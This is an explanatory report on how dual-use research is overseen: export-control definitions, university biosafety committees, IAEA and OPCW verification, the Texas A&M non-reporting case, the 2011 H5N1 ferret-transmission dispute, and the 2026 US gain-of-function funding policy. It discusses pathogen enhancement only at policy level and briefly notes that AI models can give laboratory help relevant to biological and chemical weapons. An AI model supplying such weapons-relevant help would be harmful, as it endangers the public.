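# Universities, dual-use research and international verification

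## What dual-use research is and who checks it

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results, materials or methods to cause harm or make weapons. Much of it happens at universities. University committees review it, funding agencies set conditions, and international inspectors may ask to see laboratories in nuclear science and chemistry.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus as a case study in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). The work helped to explain why that strain killed so many people, and it also showed that a laboratory can rebuild a pandemic virus that no longer circulates. In chemistry, Gerhard Schrader was looking for insecticides for the German firm IG Farben in 1936 when he made tabun, the first nerve agent. Nuclear chemists can separate plutonium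 from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in a reactor or a bomb. In AI, the philosopher Martin Hähnel gives the example of a pattern-recognition algorithm that could pick out cancer cells or military targets (*Conceptualizing dual use*, 2024).

AI also adds to the risks of older kinds of dual-use research. General-purpose models can supply laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, reports that some of this help is relevant to biological and chemical weapons. The same abilities are useful to hospital laboratories, so few people favor a simple ban.

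### Purpose, outcome or list

These examples are easy to classify, but writing a rule that classifies new projects is harder. Three common kinds of rule sort projects by the purpose of the work, its possible outcome, or whether it involves items on a list.

The term "dual-use" comes from export control law, which requires a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreign countries or, in some cases, to foreign nationals inside the country. The European Union's 2021 regulation defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", includes anything that helps to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and lists the controlled items in an annex. Hähnel compares four definitions and finds this legal one by far the most precise, but objects that it settles which materials count without explaining what they have in common.

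A list is easy to apply but slow to change, as AI shows. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, found that none of the widely accepted multilateral regimes expressly classified advanced AI models as dual-use. Some regimes control software for weapons development, and those controls might cover AI models indirectly. But the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, excludes software that is generally available to the public, as many AI models are.

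Sorting research by purpose is difficult because the result depends on whose purpose counts. The researcher's own aim is nearly always respectable, so a test of that aim would let almost everything through. If the test is what some later user might intend, almost anything qualifies, since (as Hähnel points out) a person can turn even a harmless object into a weapon. The usual compromise is to separate civilian from military uses. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) argue that this distinction is a poor guide to right and wrong. One of their examples is a quantum brain scanner that can assess soldiers for blast injuries, a military use that few people would want to stop. Conversely, a terrorist who releases a pathogen does harm without being a military user. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens want to judge a technology by how people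 develop and use it, which is a reasonable position in ethics but gives a grants office little guidance.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) defines the research it covers by outcome. It applies to work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven results, such as easier spread or a wider range of hosts, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy it replaced relied on a list. Its first criterion was whether the research involved listed agents and toxins, according to the University of California's guide *Category 1 and Category 2 Research*. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas because no set of lists can cover everything that biology will produce.

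The policy creates uncertainty because researchers now have to predict an experiment's result before running it. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not recognise when their work has dual-use potential. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will complicate matters. Beyond this policy, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites interviews with 130 people in academia, government, industry and policy, 74% of whom called for clearer governance standards.

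Dual-use research has no single agreed definition, and perhaps doesn't need one, because the people who check it apply different tests. A customs officer has to match a shipment against a list, a funder can ask what a proposed project might lead to, and a university deciding whether to accept a defence ministry's money asks about the project's purpose. Confusion arises when all three assess the same project and each reaches a different answer.

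### Three levels of checking

The university does the first check. A committee of scientists, sometimes with outside members, reviews a project before it starts. Under the 2026 U.S. policy, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether the work falls into a regulated category. If it may, the researcher and a university review body of at least five members with life-science expertise must analyse the risks and benefits. Such committees see more than anyone else will, because they can read the protocol and talk to the people involved in person. But their members are largely the researcher's colleagues. The policy bars members with a conflict of interest in the research under review, but it can't do much about the general reluctance to block a colleague's work.

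A government office or funding agency oversees the university, with power that comes from law or from funding. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) points out that many earlier U.S. rules bound only researchers with government grants and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments. The 2026 policy goes a little further by requiring universities that take federal life-science money to also report risky research funded by other sources. Institutions that take no federal money are strongly encouraged, but not required, to follow the policy.

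Other countries arrange this level differently. The National Academies' workshop report *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) found that few countries' research rules mention dual use by name. Governments more often rely on controls over particular pathogens, rules for genetically modified organisms, and export controls. Some also have advisory boards. France's has six members, three from government agencies and three nominated by the Academy of Sciences. Israel's has 15 members and advises the health ministry on a law about research with disease agents.

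University committees and funders carry out oversight, which means deciding whether a project is acceptable. International bodies carry out verification, which means collecting evidence that lets one party to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. They are often mistaken for a higher authority that reviews the decisions of committees and funders. The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), by a panel of government experts, describes verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) emphasises that verification gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules.

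Treaty compliance and approval by a funder or committee are separate tests. An experiment that makes a virus spread more easily, in order to design a vaccine, may be lawful under every treaty, and a funder may still refuse it as too dangerous. Conversely, a country's committees might approve every project they review while its army runs a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Committee approvals would not reassure a suspicious neighbouring country, which has no way of knowing whether the committees were free to refuse.

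The UN panel conceded that when states buy or develop dual-use items, inspectors may be unable to detect a violation or to confirm that what they found is illicit. The panel also wanted to balance verification against the protection of legitimate national security and commercial secrets. Universities have a similar concern about disclosing unpublished results.

### The IAEA, the OPCW and the Biological Weapons Convention

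The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, through a system called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material and where it is, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities". The latter are places that hold only small amounts of nuclear material, and they include many universities. By the end of June 2025, according to the IAEA, 144 states had also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

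*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that the IAEA checks whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Inspectors check correctness largely by measuring what the state has shown them. Completeness is harder to check, because they must look for things the state has not mentioned. When the IAEA is satisfied on both counts, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A 2026 statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported that 75 states had received this conclusion and that evaluations were continuing for another 63 that had the necessary agreements in force.

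The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and sorts dangerous chemicals into schedules by risk. Member states declare certain chemicals and the sites that make or handle them, and OPCW inspectors visit sites. In his foreword to the 2007 panel report, the UN Secretary-General called these the most far-reaching verification arrangements in any disarmament agreement to date. The convention permits research and medical uses, so a university chemist may lawfully work with a substance that others could use as a weapon in larger amounts.

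The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has a small support unit in Geneva, but nobody with the authority to inspect laboratories. Instead, it requires its members to pass national laws. According to a paper on the National Academies website, the members urged one another in 2008 to develop national oversight of science in proportion to the risk, to avoid undue restrictions on research and publication. Checks on a university microbiologist's work therefore almost always stop at the national level.

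### How a university meets a verification body

These treaties bind states, not universities, so neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can make demands of a professor. The government passes laws that turn its treaty promises into duties for people on its territory. A national authority, the government office that deals with the verification body, collects information from universities and firms. The state uses that information in a declaration, a formal statement to the verification body about the activities, sites or materials that an agreement covers. Inspectors who want to visit a campus go through the government.

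This arrangement makes a university's carelessness the state's problem. If a department forgets to report an old store of uranium compounds, the national declaration is incomplete, and outsiders may mistake the oversight for concealment. Some governments are badly placed to prevent this. The 2007 panel observed that certain states have serious problems monitoring individuals and non-governmental bodies on their territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups, also requires national laws. By December 2016, 152 countries had outlawed the use of biological weapons by such groups, according to the 2018 National Academies report, but a law does not ensure that a government knows what is in its laboratories' freezers.

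A university can meet a verification body in four ways:

1. as a place that the state declares and inspectors visit;
2. as a laboratory that analyses the samples inspectors bring back;
3. as a source of methods, advice and trained staff;
4. as a publisher whose papers serve as evidence.

Being a declared site mostly burdens a university with records and escorted visits, though it also lets the university show that its work is peaceful. Analysing samples is closer to a privilege, because it brings money and standing, but it requires strict quality tests and confidentiality. VERIFIN, a laboratory at the University of Helsinki, does this work for the OPCW. Giving advice is the most ordinary form of contact. The 2007 UN panel included a professor of international law from Kyoto University, and one of its consultants ran a centre on treaty compliance at Carleton University in Ottawa.

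Publication differs from the other checks because analysts can use a university's papers without its agreement or knowledge. Scientific papers show what a country's researchers can do and what equipment they have. An analyst who reads about an experiment that is missing from a state's declaration can ask that state about it. The openness of universities therefore helps verification, even if it makes oversight harder.

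### Why universities are hard to oversee

Academics earn their reputations by publishing, which makes their methods available to everyone, including people who might misuse them. Few venues check for potential misuse before publication. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the major AI conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risk, and predicts that researchers will resist limits on how others may use their work. Export controls only partly fill the gap because they exempt certain kinds of research activity, as *Setting the Publication of Dual Use Research Under the Export Authorisation Process* explains.

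Universities are also run more loosely than companies or weapons laboratories. Each research group picks its own questions, raises its own money and changes direction when a result looks interesting. The head of a university may not know what a particular group did last month. A project can become risky after a committee has approved it, which is why the 2026 U.S. policy requires researchers to keep re-evaluating their work and to halt it if it enters a regulated category.

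Doctoral students and visiting scholars usually leave after a few years and take their skills with them. Dublin City University (2022) tells its researchers that students and colleagues who return to their home countries will often "export" what they have learned, and that the university may have to keep some of them out of certain projects. Licence offices can do little to control these skills. Hähnel similarly says that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people never write down, crosses borders almost without barriers and escapes nearly every form of control.

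Grants give governments their strongest control over dual-use research. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work under the 2026 policy may lose current funding and face up to five years without federal life-science money. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* objects that the National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of basic research, has itself run many of the oversight schemes and delegated the work to university committees. It argues for a neutral referee who is neither hostile to scientists nor one of their funders. Researchers also have a reason to answer "no" on the form, because a "yes" leads to a review that may take 90 days, while a false "no" has consequences only if somebody checks. The new U.S. review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

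## Biosafety committees at US universities

At US universities, institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) review work with recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists have joined from different sources. Many committees also review other biological hazards. The system began with scientists who were worried about their own experiments.

### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop, for the time being, giving bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they don't naturally have. The letter also asked them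 to pause work that joined DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but they wanted scientists to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The precautions included physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and airlocks, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so the system that followed dealt with accidents much more than misuse, a gap that later rules on gain-of-function research tried to fill.

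The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into its Guidelines in June 1976. NIH made them a condition of its grants, not a law, so a university that broke them risked losing its NIH funding. The condition also covers recombinant DNA work funded by others if the university receives NIH support for such research. NIH has amended the Guidelines many times. The 2024 changes (NIH, 2024) added rules for gene drives, which are genetic modifications that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows, and gave committees and biosafety officers more duties.

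### How a project passes through a committee

A researcher who wants to work with recombinant DNA registers the project with the committee. Some low-risk experiments are exempt, and others can start as soon as the researcher notifies the committee. A few also need NIH's approval. NIH's *Notice Pertinent to the April 2002 Revisions* (2002) gives the example of cloning toxins that are lethal at doses below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight.

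In a sample project from NIH's draft template for committee minutes (2026), a researcher proposes to inject mice with a disabled virus that carries the gene for part of the tetanus toxin. The gene works only in cells that contain a particular enzyme, which human cells don't make, so a worker accidentally stuck by the needle should not produce the toxin. The registration describes the virus, the source of the gene, the animals and the procedures.

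The committee starts with the organism's risk group. Group 1 organisms don't cause disease in healthy adults, while group 4 organisms cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually can't treat. The virus in the sample project normally belongs to group 1, but the Guidelines don't place it there automatically if it carries a toxin gene.

The committee then chooses a containment level, also from 1 to 4, which determines the equipment and working practices. The level often matches the risk group, but it can differ because the procedure matters too. Injecting an animal involves a needle, and spinning or shaking a sample can throw droplets into the air. NIH's sample minutes assign level 2 to the injection and the following 72 hours, then level 1 to housing the mice, with extra care over needles and handling. In a survey by ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals,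 one respondent complained that people now treat risk groups and containment levels as interchangeable.

The committee can approve the project as it stands, approve it with conditions, or defer it until the researcher supplies more information. The minutes record the vote and any conflicts of interest. If the approval has conditions, someone has to check that they are met. The biosafety officer might, for instance, inspect the safety cabinets before work starts. The committee also receives the results of later laboratory inspections.

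If a technician on this project jabs a finger with a used needle, the university may have to tell NIH immediately. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* web page, universities must immediately report any spill or accident at level 2 that clearly exposes someone, and any that may have exposed someone at levels 3 and 4. They have 30 days to report other significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses. NIH may ask for more information or, as in one of its sample entries, reply that it needs none.

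### Members and public records

A biosafety committee needs at least five members, and at least two must have no other connection with the institution. These outside members represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. Together, the members need enough expertise to judge the work they review, and a university that tests gene transfer in people must include an expert in that field. *IBC self assessment* (2014), NIH's checklist for universities, also instructs them to send NIH a list of members with biographical sketches every year.

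NIH recommends, but does not require, that at least one outside member be present when a committee does business. ABSA International told NIH that limits on how far away outside members may live, along with NIH's view of what counts as a conflict of interest, shrink the pool of willing candidates. It wants universities to decide both matters themselves. That would make seats easier to fill, but it would also give universities more say over who oversees them.

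Anyone may read a committee's minutes. For decades people had to ask the university for them, but NIH now requires universities to post minutes online for meetings held on or after June 1, 2025. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page, for example, lists a meeting in every month from June 2025 to March 2026. Universities may remove trade secrets and details that would compromise security, but not the names of committee members or lead researchers.

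### Evidence on how committees perform

In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, carried out the best-known test of these committees by asking about 400 of them for minutes of their recent meetings. Many didn't supply them. Some of the minutes that arrived had large parts blacked out, and others showed committees that seldom met or that approved projects with little sign of discussion. The group was not neutral, and a committee with poor minutes may still review projects carefully. But the Guidelines required universities to give the public their minutes on request, so refusing to do so broke the Guidelines.

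NIH staff also visit institutions, sometimes after a problem and sometimes to review a committee's work and advise it. They can confirm that the committee has the right members, keeps records and trains researchers. Judging whether it made good decisions is much harder, because they would have to repeat the risk assessments.

More recent evidence comes mainly from the people who run the system. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. They discussed a federal policy on dual-use research that the government has since withdrawn. Participants supported the policy's aims but said its wording was ambiguous and the work it required was unfunded, and they expected universities to interpret the same rule differently. One said that the staff who had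 to carry it out "literally don't know how to apply this". The organisers invited participants through professional networks, and the workshop did not examine committees' decisions, so it can't show how often reviews go wrong.

Gillum and colleagues also cite Basbug and others, who found that senior scientists with high standing often resist safety requirements. This makes it even harder to block a colleague's project. Several respondents to ABSA International's surveys wanted biosafety committees to have the same authority as the committees that review research on people and animals. One, whose comment received nine likes, said that standards vary wildly between institutions and that NIH should consider a university's safety record when it awards grants. Another asked whether some institutions under-report incidents.

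### Texas A&M University

Texas A&M is the best-known case of a university that did not report laboratory infections and exposures. In February 2006 a laboratory worker there helped clean a chamber used to expose mice to airborne *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long and debilitating fever. The worker became ill, and doctors took weeks to diagnose brucellosis. The same year, blood tests showed that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

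Both bacteria were on the federal list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that the government controls because they could be used as weapons. Laboratories that held them had to report such exposures immediately to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The law imposed this duty separately from the NIH Guidelines. Texas A&M reported neither the infection nor the exposures at the time.

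The Texas A&M cases came to light because Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project's US office, requested the university's records under Texas public information law, not through the university's biosafety committee or a federal inspector. Texas A&M reported the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, about a year after the diagnosis, and the Sunshine Project made it public. The Q fever exposures became public in June. The CDC then suspended all the university's work with select agents. Its inspectors found further violations, including missing vials of *Brucella*, unapproved experiments, and unauthorised people working with the agents. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty under the select agent rules, and the CDC let the research resume.

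The university had practical reasons not to report. A report would have brought inspectors, who could stop the research. Silence would do the university no harm unless someone found out, and the people most likely to know were its employees. Concealment eventually harmed the university far more than an early report probably would have, but only because an outsider requested the right documents. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined the case in 2007 and listed removing the barriers to reporting among the main lessons. It also called for staff to be trained in the specific agents they handle, and for doctors to know which agents those are.

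This case shows why a low number of reported accidents is weak evidence of safety, since a careful laboratory and a secretive one may both report none. A single case can't show how common concealment is.

### The draft policy of August 2026

On August 19, 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. In NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency gives its reasons as changes in science over nearly 50 years and a wish to remove "red tape for low-risk research". The main changes, which NIH (2026) also set out in a comparison table, are these:

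| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Biomedical laboratory research with any biohazard, including unmodified pathogens and toxins |
| Low-risk projects | The committee can't delegate its review | One member or a small group may approve certain classes of project |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | NIH must approve the first request for agents in risk groups 3 and 4; the committee decides on group 2 and on later requests |
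| Institution's commitment | Registers its committee and updates NIH yearly | An official signs an assurance, which needs NIH approval and lasts four years |
| Incident reports | The public can obtain them from NIH on request | The university posts them all online, but sends NIH only the more serious ones |

The wider scope would close a gap. Under the Guidelines, a microbiologist who adds a harmless marker gene to a dangerous bacterium may need the committee's approval, while a colleague who grows the unmodified bacterium does not, unless the university has its own rule. The draft would cover both, and would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. Private laboratories with no NIH funding would remain outside it, although NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

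According to *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by the research training provider CITI Program, the draft has three levels of review, keeps the two outside members and allows approvals to last up to three years. It also proposes a centre to analyse incident data, which could help laboratories learn from one another's accidents.

The changes to incident reports are the most relevant to the Texas A&M problem. Universities would no longer have to tell NIH when a technician jabbed a finger at level 2, unless the injury needed treatment specific to the agent. They would always have to report a confirmed or possible laboratory infection. The draft form from NIH (2026) would require a timeline, the worker's training, any departure from approved procedures, the root cause and the corrective action, in plain language where possible. The university would then publish the report on its own website,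 naming no one involved except the lead researcher.

Publication would help outsiders like Hammond, who would not have to know what to ask for. It might also make universities more reluctant to write reports, because each one would be public. Publication would still depend on someone inside the university admitting an incident. It is also uncertain how the draft would apply to cases like Texas A&M's, because research that another federal agency also regulates may proceed under that agency's oversight once it has the necessary approvals, and much work with select agents could fall under this provision.

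Before writing the draft, NIH held six regional listening sessions and a series of smaller meetings, and received more than 200 comments. ABSA International asked for a wider scope, lighter review of low-risk work and reporting based on risk, and the draft moves towards all three. At a February meeting that NIH (2026) summarised, members of the University of Chicago's committee also thought the wider scope was appropriate. But ABSA International wanted committees to be able to delegate more than the draft allows. Its proposal included well-understood genetic changes to group 2 organisms, while the draft's list of what committees can delegate covers these organisms only in their unmodified form.

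In NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), some members of the American Society for Microbiology suggested giving campus biosafety officers more authority in place of NIH approval for certain experiments. Some members thought non-medical plant research was outside a biosafety committee's job, while others warned that nobody would review plant work that didn't need a Department of Agriculture permit. The draft takes the first view and leaves out genetically modified plants.

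The burden of the new duties may be the hardest problem. In NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), campus safety staff raised concerns about the strain on smaller institutions and made the case for anonymous incident reporting. Delegated review would save time on simple projects, but committees would also take on pathogens and toxins that many have never had to review. Universities are also preparing for the separate federal policy on gain-of-function research, which must be fully in effect by January 17, 2027, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026).

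NIH accepted comments on the biosafety draft until October 19, 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, and until then the existing Guidelines apply.

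## The 2011 bird flu experiments and the funding rules that followed

Biosafety committees mainly judge whether a laboratory can carry out an experiment without an accident. Two bird flu projects had passed local reviews of this kind, and serious objections came only in 2011, when the researchers tried to publish. The dispute shaped most of the current US rules on dangerous pathogen research.

### The experiments and the dispute over publication

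H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people. By early 2012 WHO had counted nearly 600 confirmed human cases since 2003, and more than half of those patients had died. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two groups tried to find out, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC, the university medical centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do.

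Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a biological agent a new or stronger property. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, these two NIH-funded projects made the term common in public debate. Wisconsin's biosafety committee had approved Kawaoka's work, and the Dutch authorities had licensed the genetic modification in Rotterdam. These reviews dealt mainly with containment. No rule required anyone to decide in advance whether the results would be safe to publish.

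Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to read both. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding on the journals.

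Redaction was hard to put into practice. Public health laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted the details so they could look for the same changes in wild viruses, but the government had no way to give them the full papers while withholding them from everyone else. The information was also already spreading, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September, and editors and referees had copies of the manuscripts.

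On February 16 and 17, 2012, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, among them both lead researchers, journal editors and specialists from countries that supply flu samples. They favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review the laboratories' safety. The US government then asked the NSABB to consider revised manuscripts. On March 30 its members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board also heard that the findings could help with surveillance.

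Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained to NIH afterwards that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped the work themselves. In January 2012, 39 of them, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They extended it to a year, and the people who wanted to do the experiments decided when it would end. Like the pause before Asilomar, it worked because the field was small and its leaders had signed.

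Publication was a poor point for a first check on the research. By then the altered viruses were already in freezers in Rotterdam and Madison, so withholding the papers could not reduce the risk of an accident. At best, it could have made deliberate misuse harder.

### The Dutch export licence

Unlike the NSABB, the Dutch government could use export control law. European rules cover certain pathogens and the technology for producing them, and the government held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to a journal in the United States counted as an export. It told Erasmus MC to apply for a licence. Fouchier at first threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

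Erasmus MC went to court, arguing that it had never needed permission because the law exempts "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It found that the project had a practical aim, so it was not basic research in the legal sense, and that the paper's methods went beyond what others had already published.

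The first finding put virologists in an awkward position. They had stressed how useful the results would be for spotting dangerous strains when they sought public money and defended the experiments, but to avoid export control they had to stress that the work had no particular practical aim. Much medical research has the same problem, which is one reason the ruling alarmed scientists well beyond flu research.

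Erasmus MC appealed, and in July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, because the university already had its licence and so had nothing to gain from the case. The court did not decide whether a scientific manuscript of this kind needs a licence. A Dutch researcher with a similar paper still has to ask the licence office for permission, which it can refuse.

### US rules from 2012 to 2025

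The US government issued its first policy on March 29, 2012, while the NSABB was meeting to reconsider the two papers. Four more followed, each widening or replacing earlier ones:

| Year | Policy | What triggers a review | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents and toxins | The funding agency |
| 2014 | Institutional dual-use policy | The same experiments and list | The university, then the agency |
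| 2017 | Framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens | Making a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | A panel in the health department |
| 2024 | Merged policy | A longer list (category 1) or enhanced pandemic pathogens (category 2) | The university and agency, plus the department's panel for category 2 |
| 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | The university and agency, plus a single federal review body |

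The 2014 policy gave universities a formal role in reviewing research whose results others could directly misuse to threaten public health, farming or national security. NIH told them to set up review arrangements within a year, by September 24, 2015.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that summer had increased the pressure to act, the Obama administration went further and paused funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that the White House also ordered expert reviews of the whole biosafety and biosecurity system that year. During the pause, the contractor Gryphon Scientific analysed the risks and benefits of the research for the NSABB, whose recommendations were meant to lead to a permanent policy. NSABB (2016) set out this plan at its May meeting.

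The first Trump administration let funding resume in 2017, on condition that a panel within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous projects. The panel later cleared further bird flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. It reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years and depended on NIH to refer them. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that critics have long argued that none of these policies restricted the most dangerous experiments.

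The 2024 policy merged the two kinds of oversight. In *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, West and Bohn (2025) expected the policy to bring university committees many more projects, partly because it covered even small amounts of toxins that earlier rules had exempted. A university would send NIH its decision on whether a project fell into either category, an analysis of the risks and benefits, and, for regulated projects, a plan to reduce the risks. NIH had to check the category and approve the plan before the work could go ahead. West and Bohn advised universities to start surveying their researchers at once, because the rules would apply from May 6, 2025.

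On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 rules. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered. OSTP missed the September deadline by more than ten months.

In June 2025, NIH said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspend support for all other such research. The University of Maine reproduced the definition, which covered work that enhances the ability of an infectious agent or toxin to cause disease or spread. NIH required every institution it funded to check its projects for such work, including collaborations that involved no money, according to the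 University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. The University of North Carolina at Charlotte told its researchers to pause any experiment that might qualify and fill in a survey (UNC Charlotte's *Gain of Function (GoF) Q&A*).

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The policy dated July 20, 2026, which the government released eight days later, bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

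1. making the harm that a biological agent causes worse;
2. weakening the body's immune response to it, or the protection that a vaccine gives;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, easier to transmit or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
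7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The project must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's example for public health is an uncontrolled spread of disease that fills hospitals until the health system cannot cope. Losses to farming or trade, or a release of hazardous information, can also count. This condition keeps much ordinary microbiology out of the ban, such as the routine student work of making harmless laboratory bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

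A second class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to the same serious consequences. A project counts only if scientists in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Agencies may fund projects in this class after a federal review.

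Researchers therefore have to tell a substantial risk from a merely non-trivial one, but the policy gives no numbers for either. If a virologist puts the chance of easier transmission at 5%, one reviewer might ban the project and another send it for review. In September 2026, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* urged agencies to base the definition on objective criteria that both expert reviewers and AI systems could apply.

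### How a proposal moves through the system

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants NIH funding to study how a flu virus might become resistant to a new antiviral drug. Doctors would want to know how quickly the drug could stop working. But drug resistance is the third outcome on the list, so she has to consider the policy before she applies.

The researcher first decides whether the project meets either definition and signs an attestation. If she thinks it may be potential gain-of-function research, she and the university's committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The government encourages universities to add local residents and biosafety committee members to the expert committee. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate, and the university separately attests that the researcher classified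 the work correctly.

If NIH is interested in the proposal, it asks the researcher for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan has to change the experiment itself so that no prohibited research takes place. The researcher might, for example, use a weakened strain that does not cause disease. The plan also covers matters such as cybersecurity, access to the laboratory and advance notice to journals. The policy's wording is confusing because it allows agencies to fund potential gain-of-function research after review, yet states that a mitigation plan is not a plan for carrying out such research.

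NIH passes the documents to a federal review body that serves all the funding agencies. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, although the agencies set it up and government officials will sit on it alongside outside specialists. Its members need expertise in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics and law enforcement, and intelligence agencies can contribute information. The body should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable", so it may take longer. In a declared health or farming emergency, or for work critical to national security, agency heads can ask for a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days.

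The review body makes a recommendation, and NIH decides whether to fund the project. If it does, the university committee checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. She must stop if the risk increases. If the virus unexpectedly shows signs of a prohibited outcome, she must stop immediately and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours.

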